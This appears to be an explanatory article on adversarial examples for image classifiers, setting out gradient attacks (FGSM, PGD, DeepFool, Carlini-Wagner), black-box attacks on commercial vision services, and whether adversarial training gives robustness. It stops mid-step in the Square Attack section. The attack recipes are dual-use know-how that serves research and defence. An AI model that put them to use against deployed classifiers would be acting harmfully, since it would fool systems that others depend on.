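# Adversarial examples as training data: does retraining classifiers on the inputs they get wrong make them robust?

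## What are adversarial examples, and what does training on them mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a neural network labels correctly, and a slightly altered copy that looks the same to the human eye but gets a wrong label. One remedy is to collect such inputs, attach their correct labels and train the classifier on them. Researchers have tried this since 2013, first on images and later on malware and text. It is much harder to establish whether the resulting classifier resists attack in general or only handles the inputs it was trained on.

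### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in greyscale and three (red, green and blue) in colour. So an image classifier is a function $f$ from lists of $m$ numbers to the labels $1,\dots,k$. A neural network computes this function through many layers of arithmetic, and training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Usually the network assigns each label a probability and returns the most probable one.

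Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$. The loss is small when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a high probability to the correct label $y$ of the input $x$, and large when that probability is low. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a network that puts 99% on the correct label has a loss of about 0.01, and one that puts 1% on it has a loss of about 4.6.

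The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. During training the relevant numbers are the weights, and the training program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. That gives, for every pixel value, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and how steeply. For a small change $r$ to the input,

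$$J(\theta, x + r, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x J \cdot r .$$

The last term is a sum over all the pixel values. Random changes mostly cancel out in this sum, but thousands of changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large rise in the loss if each has the right sign.

### How an adversarial example differs from an ordinary error

An adversarial example is made by starting from an input that the classifier labels correctly, called the seed input, and searching for an alteration that changes the label. Every classifier also makes mistakes on unaltered inputs, but these are not adversarial examples. For instance, a network that labels 98% of handwritten digits correctly still mislabels two in a hundred, including some scrawls that people would hesitate over too.

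The alteration must also leave the correct answer unchanged, a requirement known as label preservation. If a search alters a 3 until people read it as an 8, and the classifier answers "8", the classifier is correct. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines adversarial examples more loosely, as any modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The stricter definition matters more for training data, because developers usually copy the seed's label to the altered inputs without checking each one. If the alteration has changed the correct answer, the copied label is wrong.

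Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on the simple linear classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) started the present field and coined the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based attack the same year. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, they made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

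They also compared the search with random noise. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, the search found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel that made it mislabel every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Nearly every image therefore had a mislabeled input close to it, but in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

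Szegedy and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples made for one model cause errors in another. This network mislabelled 20.3% of those made for a slightly larger one.

### Threat models and budgets

Any claim about robustness depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the weights and so compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues also require a white-box attacker to know the training data and training settings, and they use "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Real attackers rarely have white-box access, but developers who attack their own model to collect training data always do.

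To say how large a change is, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns the whole list of changes $r$ into one number. Two norms cover most of the work on images:

- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value: $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$.
- The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest norm a perturbation can have under the threat model. Szegedy and colleagues set no budget and minimised the perturbation's $L_2$ norm instead. In most later work, researchers fix $\epsilon$ in advance and look for any perturbation within that budget that causes an error.

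A very common budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $L_\infty$ norm. Digital images typically store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value rise or fall by up to eight steps. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 0 to 11. Blue stops at 0 because the altered image must still be valid. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, describes how attacks enforce this by clipping values to the permitted range. Eight steps is about 3% of the range, which is hard to see, but the attacker can change every value at once, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

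Robustness under the $L_\infty$ norm doesn't imply robustness under the $L_2$ norm, or vice versa, because a change can fit within one budget and exceed the other. Moving all 3,072 values by eight steps stays within the $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, but it gives an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74, which exceeds an $L_2$ budget of, say, 0.5. Under that $L_2$ budget, an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by only about two steps. The attacker could also shift a single value by half the full range, which the $L_\infty$ budget doesn't allow.

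Limiting the norm of a change is only a stand-in for preserving the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the $L_\infty$ norm by arguing that if every pixel changes by less than the precision of the image format, the altered image carries no new information, so its label should stay the same. This argument covers only changes below 1/255. The only justification for a limit of 8/255 is that people still see the same object.

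### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the datasets

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. If a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. An attack that found more adversarial examples would lower the robust accuracy, so a high figure may mean that few errors exist within the budget, or that the attack failed to find them.

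Four public image collections appear often in this research. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of the digits on house fronts, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, also 32 by 32, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet, in its usual benchmark version, contains about 1.3 million training photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects, at much higher resolution.

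Results on MNIST are a poor guide to results on other datasets. Nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can easily read the digits even after pixel changes of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is eight times the usual limit for colour photographs.

### The first attempts to train on the errors

Szegedy and colleagues already saw that the adversarial examples they found could be used for training. They compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which developers pick out the training images a model handles badly, give them more weight and train the model further. In their own trial on MNIST, they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data throughout. The test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with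 a standard safeguard against overfitting, but only when they also generated adversarial versions of the signals passing between the network's layers. These results show better accuracy on unaltered digits, but they don't show whether a new search would have fooled the network just as easily as before.

Going further was difficult because every example needed its own lengthy optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this with a single step along the sign of the input gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which was fast enough to regenerate examples throughout training. They gave clean and altered inputs equal weight, and computed the altered ones against the current model. On MNIST, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, their network's error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% with ordinary training to 17.9% with adversarial training.

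As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. Their error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adding altered images therefore did almost nothing unless the alterations were chosen to cause errors. However, the test used the same one-step attack that generated the training examples, so the 17.9% error rate is best read as a lower bound on the error that a stronger attacker could cause.

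### Two ways of using errors as data

Developers now use adversarial examples in training in two quite different ways.

One round of retraining uses a fixed set of adversarial examples. A developer trains a classifier, searches for inputs that the finished model gets wrong, adds them to the training data with the correct labels, and trains once more. This is a natural way to use the output of a test generator, a software-testing tool that produces inputs on which a model fails.

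Adversarial training generates new examples throughout training instead of using a fixed set. At each step, the training program takes a batch of inputs, searches for adversarial examples against the model's current weights, and updates the weights using what it finds. When the same input comes up again, the program runs a new search against the changed model.

Some authors use "adversarial training" loosely for both procedures. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for the iterative one, which adds new, correctly labeled examples throughout training. They note that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers clean accuracy. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new taxonomy under the same title, open for comment until December 18. Its announcement focuses on attacks on agentic systems and does not mention adversarial training.

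We can expect the two procedures to give different results because retraining changes the model's weights and therefore its gradients, so the inputs that fool the new model need not be the ones that fooled the old one. A fixed set of errors does not change with the model, and it is also too small to cover the possible inputs. Within a budget of 8/255, each mid-range brightness value can take 17 settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Even a set with a thousand errors per image omits almost all of these versions, and the retrained model could learn to classify the collected errors correctly while still misclassifying inputs very close to them.

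Goodfellow and colleagues report relevant figures, though they didn't test a fixed set. Examples made against their adversarially trained network fooled the original network 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples made against the original itself, so the directions that cause errors had evidently shifted during training. But examples made against the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made against the new one did. Either the two networks' errors still overlapped considerably, or the one-step search had become less effective against the new network.

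One argument for a single round of retraining is that it takes less computation. With 60,000 training images and 100 passes through the data, it needs 60,000 searches, while adversarial training needs six million. A single round may also be enough when the errors share a cause that a modest number of examples can fix. If a classifier fails on dark photographs because its training data contained hardly any, a few thousand correctly labeled dark photographs could plausibly fix the problem permanently. It is less clear that errors scattered through thousands of pixel directions share such a cause.

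## How do gradients reveal inputs that a classifier gets wrong?

Thousands of changes to an image, each too small to see, can flip the label a classifier gives it if each change follows the sign of the gradient. The effect of the signs is easiest to calculate in a classifier with no hidden layers.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier decides between "cat" and "dog" by computing a score

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m + b$$

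and answers "cat" when the score is positive. The input is a CIFAR-10 image, so $m = 3072$, and every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) wants to lower the score. The best plan is to darken every value that has a positive weight and brighten every value that has a negative one, each by the full 0.031. A single move of this kind lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all of them together lower it by

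$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, about half of the moves raise the score and half lower it. What remains after they cancel typically grows with the square root of the number of moves:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017 .$$

If the image starts with a score of 0.5, the logistic formula converts that to a 62% probability of "cat". The aligned change lowers the score to −0.46, or 39%, so the classifier's answer becomes "dog". A random change typically leaves the score between 0.48 and 0.52. To flip the label, it would have to move the score nearly 29 times as far as it typically does.

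The number of inputs matters because the budget limits how far each value can move, but not how many values move. Goodfellow and colleagues express the aligned change in score as the product of the budget, the average weight size and the number of inputs. With the same weights, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values) would give an aligned change of 47 and a random one of about 0.12. A classifier with more inputs might have smaller weights, but even if they shrink just enough to keep the effect of random noise constant, the aligned change still grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

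Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression, a linear model, that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered digits to 99% after an aligned change with a budget of 0.25. So adversarial examples don't require a deep or complicated classifier.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but a small change $r$ raises its loss by roughly $\nabla_x J \cdot r$, so the entries of the gradient play the part of the weights. To make this rise as large as possible when no $r_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the attacker gives each $r_i$ the sign of its gradient entry and the full size $\epsilon$:

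$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is FGSM, and it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. It uses only the signs of the gradient entries because the $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel separately. An $L_2$ budget limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. The best single step is then proportional to the gradient itself, $r = \epsilon\,\nabla_x J / \|\nabla_x J\|_2$.

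FGSM finds the worst possible change within the budget for logistic regression, but for a network it finds the change that would be worst if the loss were linear, an approximation that may be poor by the end of the step. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) noticed that on some datasets FGSM could not fool a network on every image, however large they made $\epsilon$.

### Projected gradient descent

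The obvious fix is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the version most researchers now use, projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Random start: add to each pixel value a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Gradient step: compute the gradient at the current altered image, and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
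3. Projection: clip any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to that limit, and clip the result to the valid brightness range.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $u$ for the random start,

$$x^0 = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

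The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 out of 255, in steps of 2, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. A pixel value of 120 could therefore range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would reach 129, so the projection sets it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign because the other pixels have changed too, the value goes back to 126. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. For MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01.

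The extra steps find more errors. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially was 56.1% accurate against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Each step requires a gradient computation, which adds up quickly when the search runs inside training.

PGD can stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even if another point within the budget has a higher loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from the networks they studied, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. The conjecture also assumes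 that the gradients are informative, which is false under gradient masking. PGD remains the usual choice, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

Both FGSM and PGD also have a targeted form, in which the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss. A minimum-change attack reverses this: it requires an error and minimises the size of the change.

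$$\text{PGD:}\quad \max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+r, y) \qquad\qquad \text{minimum change:}\quad \min_r \|r\| \ \text{ such that } f(x+r) \neq y$$

PGD searches for an error within one chosen budget. A minimum-change attack gives a distance for each image, and a developer can use those distances to calculate the robust accuracy at every budget. However, each distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better search might find a closer error (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, *Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026).

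The condition "the label must change" is hard to optimise directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. For a chosen wrong label $l$ they minimised

$$c\,\|r\| + J(\theta, x+r, l)$$

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between a small change and a convincing error. They repeated the whole optimisation with different values of $c$ to get the smallest change that still produced the label $l$, which made the attack slow.

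DeepFool is much faster because it uses geometry. For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the boundary between two labels runs straight along the weights, and a formula gives the exact change:

$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

In the cat-and-dog example, this changes every pixel value by 0.016, about four brightness steps, and lowers the score from 0.5 to exactly 0. For a network, DeepFool replaces each boundary with its straight-line approximation at the current image, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total change by 1.02 so that the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 0.18 seconds for FGSM and over 50 for the L-BFGS attack. Its changes were about a fifth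 as large as FGSM's and slightly smaller than L-BFGS's.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty approach and asked which penalty works best. They compared seven, and the best produced changes about a third the size of the worst. The usual training loss did badly. Near a confidently classified image its slope is almost flat, so the attack needs a huge constant to get moving, and that same constant makes it overshoot once the slope steepens. Their preferred penalty uses the logits $Z_i$, the raw scores that the network computes before it converts them to probabilities. For a target label $t$ the attack minimises

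$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x+r) - Z_t(x+r),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The penalty stops falling once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident error. The attack finds $c$ by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value tried. It succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On ImageNet, it could make a network misclassify images by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value.

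### Near the boundary or deep inside the wrong class

The L-BFGS attack, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa = 0$ produce images just over the decision boundary, where the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the right one. Setting $\kappa$ above zero moves Carlini and Wagner's examples deeper into the wrong class. PGD also tends to end deep inside the wrong class, because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. FGSM always takes its full step, even when a shorter one would change the label, and the errors it causes are often confident too. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers to FGSM images.

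The difference can matter a great deal for training data. In the linear example, DeepFool's image has a score of −0.01 and the image that uses the full budget has a score of −0.46. Adding 0.02 to the constant $b$ corrects the first error but only raises the second score to −0.44. Real training goes further than this minimum correction, because the loss keeps falling as the score rises. But a classifier can learn to correct a set of near-boundary errors by shifting its boundary slightly, and it may stay as vulnerable as before in most of the region that the budget allows around each seed input.

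Larger changes may also alter an image's correct label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained several finished networks for five more passes on a fixed set of altered images. Training on DeepFool's images increased the average distance to the nearest error by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for one CIFAR-10 network. Training on FGSM's images sometimes reduced that distance, and it raised one MNIST network's test error from 1% to 4.4%. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's changes also reduced the benefit, and some of the enlarged changes made a 1 look like a 7.

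This result doesn't show that near-boundary examples are better training data in general. FGSM's budget was high enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so the comparison was mostly between small and very large changes, and the gain was measured with DeepFool itself. Mądry and colleagues trained their robust networks on PGD examples that could use the whole perturbation budget. Examples far inside the wrong class seem useful as long as people would still give them their original labels.

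### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier above, having been designed that way to make training easier. Szegedy and colleagues had instead described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in a highly irregular function. The success of FGSM supports the linear explanation, since the method would fail if the loss were wildly irregular at the scale of its perturbations. Carlini and Wagner also measured the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

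Neural networks aren't exactly linear, though. Many consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where the pieces begin and end. It found that the path FGSM takes crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The linear argument can still hold approximately, because a function can pass through many pieces and stay roughly straight. A more serious gap is that linearity explains how small changes add up but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

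Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns are real evidence about the label. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

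$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot \phi(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot \phi(x+r)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can change it with a small perturbation. For example, if cat photographs carried a faint texture that changed pixels by one brightness step across the whole image, that texture could predict the label very well. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to eight steps could erase it and add the texture found in dog photographs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a classifier for using such a feature.

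To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class and used targeted PGD (100 steps, $L_2$ budget 0.5) to perturb the image so that an ordinary network would output that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with the target class. An image that people see as a cat might be labeled "deer", and only the tiny perturbation connects it with deer. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

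If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. With randomly chosen targets it scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harsher version, every class had a fixed target, so all cats were labeled "deer". A network that learned from what the images visibly showed would get nearly everything wrong, but this one scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

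This is strong evidence that many adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. It is evidence against the proposal in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) that adversarial examples come from overfitting, which tilts the classifier's boundary too close to the data. It also suggests that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained separately on similar data learn the same fragile patterns.

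Not every adversarial example fits, however. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran showed how to construct ones that fool one network but not its siblings, which are networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Crawford and colleagues call these examples "adversarial bugs". When they trained on relabelled bugs, accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, so there was nothing general to learn from them. They then measured how much each ordinary PGD example shifted the average output of four sibling networks. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of the successful examples barely shifted it, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255.

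A developer who collects errors needs a different remedy for each of the two causes. Retraining from new random weights might remove a bug whether or not the bug is in the training set. An error that comes from a non-robust feature will probably return, because the feature still helps the network classify the original images. Removing that error requires new data that makes the feature unreliable.

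Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, and an attacker can add up many small interferences, much as in the linear example. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with Ilyas and colleagues' account by arguing that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and less interference to exploit.

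Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network assigned the class with 90% confidence, and counted the dimensions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. A region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy, though this correlation doesn't establish that large regions cause the fragility.

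## How are errors found without gradients?

FGSM, PGD and the minimum-change attacks all need the model's weights to compute a gradient. People who test a commercial image-recognition service don't have the weights, so they can only submit an image and read the answer. Each query takes time and may cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues pointed out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that services differ in how much each answer reveals. Google's Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for its top few labels, while Google Photos showed labels without scores.

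An attacker who cannot compute the classifier's gradients can compute gradients on a different model and use them to find inputs that may also fool the classifier. The attacker can also use the classifier's scores to work out which changes to an input help, or use only the labels it returns.

### Attacking a surrogate model

Some adversarial examples made for one network also fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues had found. An attacker can therefore train a surrogate model, attack it with FGSM or PGD, and submit the results to the real target. Training a surrogate normally requires a large labelled dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around this by having the target label the data:

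1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for their labels, and train the surrogate on them.
3. Make a new input from each existing one by taking a small step $\lambda$ along the sign of a gradient, $x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_l(x))$, where $F_l$ is the surrogate's probability for the label $l$ that the target gave.
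4. Query the target for the new labels, retrain the surrogate on the enlarged set, and go back to step 3.

The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. The set doubles in each round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds.

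"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack on an MNIST classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained for the researchers without revealing its design. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the researchers trained a surrogate. It labelled only 67% of the MNIST test images correctly, but 78.72% of the FGSM images they made on it, at a perturbation budget of 0.3, fooled the MetaMind classifier. When they started from 150 real MNIST images instead, 84.24% did.

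Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number of queries to 800 by extending only a random sample of the inputs in later rounds. Models hosted by Amazon and Google then mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting examples. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, made no queries. They trained a surrogate on 100 labelled digits and got a separate network to output a wrong label of their choice 66% of the time by altering up to 10% of the pixels.

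These early successes came mostly from handwritten digits, and transfer was less reliable on photographs. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried the surrogate attack on CIFAR-10, using FGSM with a very large budget of 0.4. The attack fooled the target 76.1% of the time when any wrong label counted, but only 11.48% of the time when it had to produce a specific label. For ImageNet-scale models, Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on the image-recognition company Clarifai in which 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

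### Robust models make better surrogates

The surrogate's training also affects how well adversarial examples transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network architectures on ImageNet and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer tests used both versions of four small architectures as surrogates and of eight larger ones as targets. With each surrogate, they altered the same 2,000 images within an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, without querying the targets. Their attack resembles PGD, but each step combines gradients from 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and carries over part of the previous steps.

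The table gives the average accuracy of the targets. The first row averages the per-model figures that Awad and colleagues list for unaltered images.

| Images made on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate (unaltered) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made with ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by only 16 points, while those made with adversarially trained surrogates lowered it by 51. Awad and colleagues emphasise that robust models are most vulnerable to one another, because that pairing gave the lowest accuracy, 13.2%. But the robust targets started from a lower accuracy, and adversarially trained surrogates reduced accuracy by about the same number of points for both kinds of target.

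A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to disturb features that other networks also use, such as an object's shape. As evidence, Awad and colleagues show maps of the pixels that matter most to each network. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network's map highlights the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's highlights feather texture and background. A few such pictures make the explanation plausible but don't establish it.

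Robust surrogates were not always better. Against an ordinary EfficientNet-B7, examples made with an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 left 14.35% accuracy, while those made with a robust EfficientNet-B0 left 22.90%. The adversarial training also used a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's, so the experiment doesn't show how well such examples transfer within the budget a model was trained for.

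Testing a robust classifier only with examples transferred from ordinary surrogates can overestimate its accuracy. Such a test would have put the accuracy of these robust targets at 48%, but examples of the same size from robust surrogates reduce it to 13%. A developer who publishes a robust model therefore also gives attackers a better surrogate.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can measure the slope of the loss directly. To find the slope for one pixel value, the attacker submits two copies of the image, one with that value raised by a tiny amount $h$ and one with it lowered by $h$:

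$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x - h e_i)}{2h} .$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If $h = 0.001$ and the two losses are 0.5004 and 0.5000, the slope is 0.2. This is the finite-difference method, and it needs two queries per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and PGD with 20 steps would take 122,880. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, one gradient takes 536,406 queries.

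ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the slopes of 128 pixel values at each iteration rather than the full gradient. This takes 256 queries, and ZOO changes only those values. It minimises a version of Carlini and Wagner's penalty that replaces the logits with the logarithms of the probabilities, since an outsider can't see the logits. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also searched for a 32-by-32 perturbation and enlarged it to fit the image. They fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image they tried, and an ImageNet network on 88.9% of images. The ImageNet attack ran for up to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per image.

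Ilyas and colleagues needed far fewer queries because they changed all the pixel values at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), picks a random direction $u$ and measures how the probability $P$ of a chosen wrong label changes when the image moves a little way along $u$ and a little way back. It repeats this for $n$ directions, multiplies each direction by its measured slope, and averages the results:

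$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[P(x + \sigma u_j) - P(x - \sigma u_j)\big]\, u_j ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the move. They used 25 directions, or 50 queries per estimate, which is 123 times fewer than the 6,144 that finite differences need on a CIFAR-10 image.

With only 25 measurements, the estimate is less accurate, because they can't determine 3,072 slopes. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment with the true gradient and 0 is none, the estimate scores about $\sqrt{25/3072} \approx 0.09$. A single random direction typically scores 0.018 in magnitude and is as likely to point downhill as uphill. But the estimate nearly always points uphill, because each random direction is multiplied by its measured slope, which reverses any direction along which $P$ falls. This is enough for an attack that takes hundreds of small steps.

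Ilyas and colleagues fed the signs of these estimates into PGD. On ImageNet, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target label for each image, they succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. They also considered a service that returns only the top label and its score. The target label has to stay on top throughout, so the search starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually moves it closer to the original image. This worked on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. With the same approach, they got Google Cloud Vision to label a picture of skiers "dog".

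### Random search

An attacker with access to scores can also do without any gradient estimate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, tried random changes and kept the ones that helped. For an $L_\infty$ budget their search runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each stripe's red, green and blue values by the full $\epsilon$.
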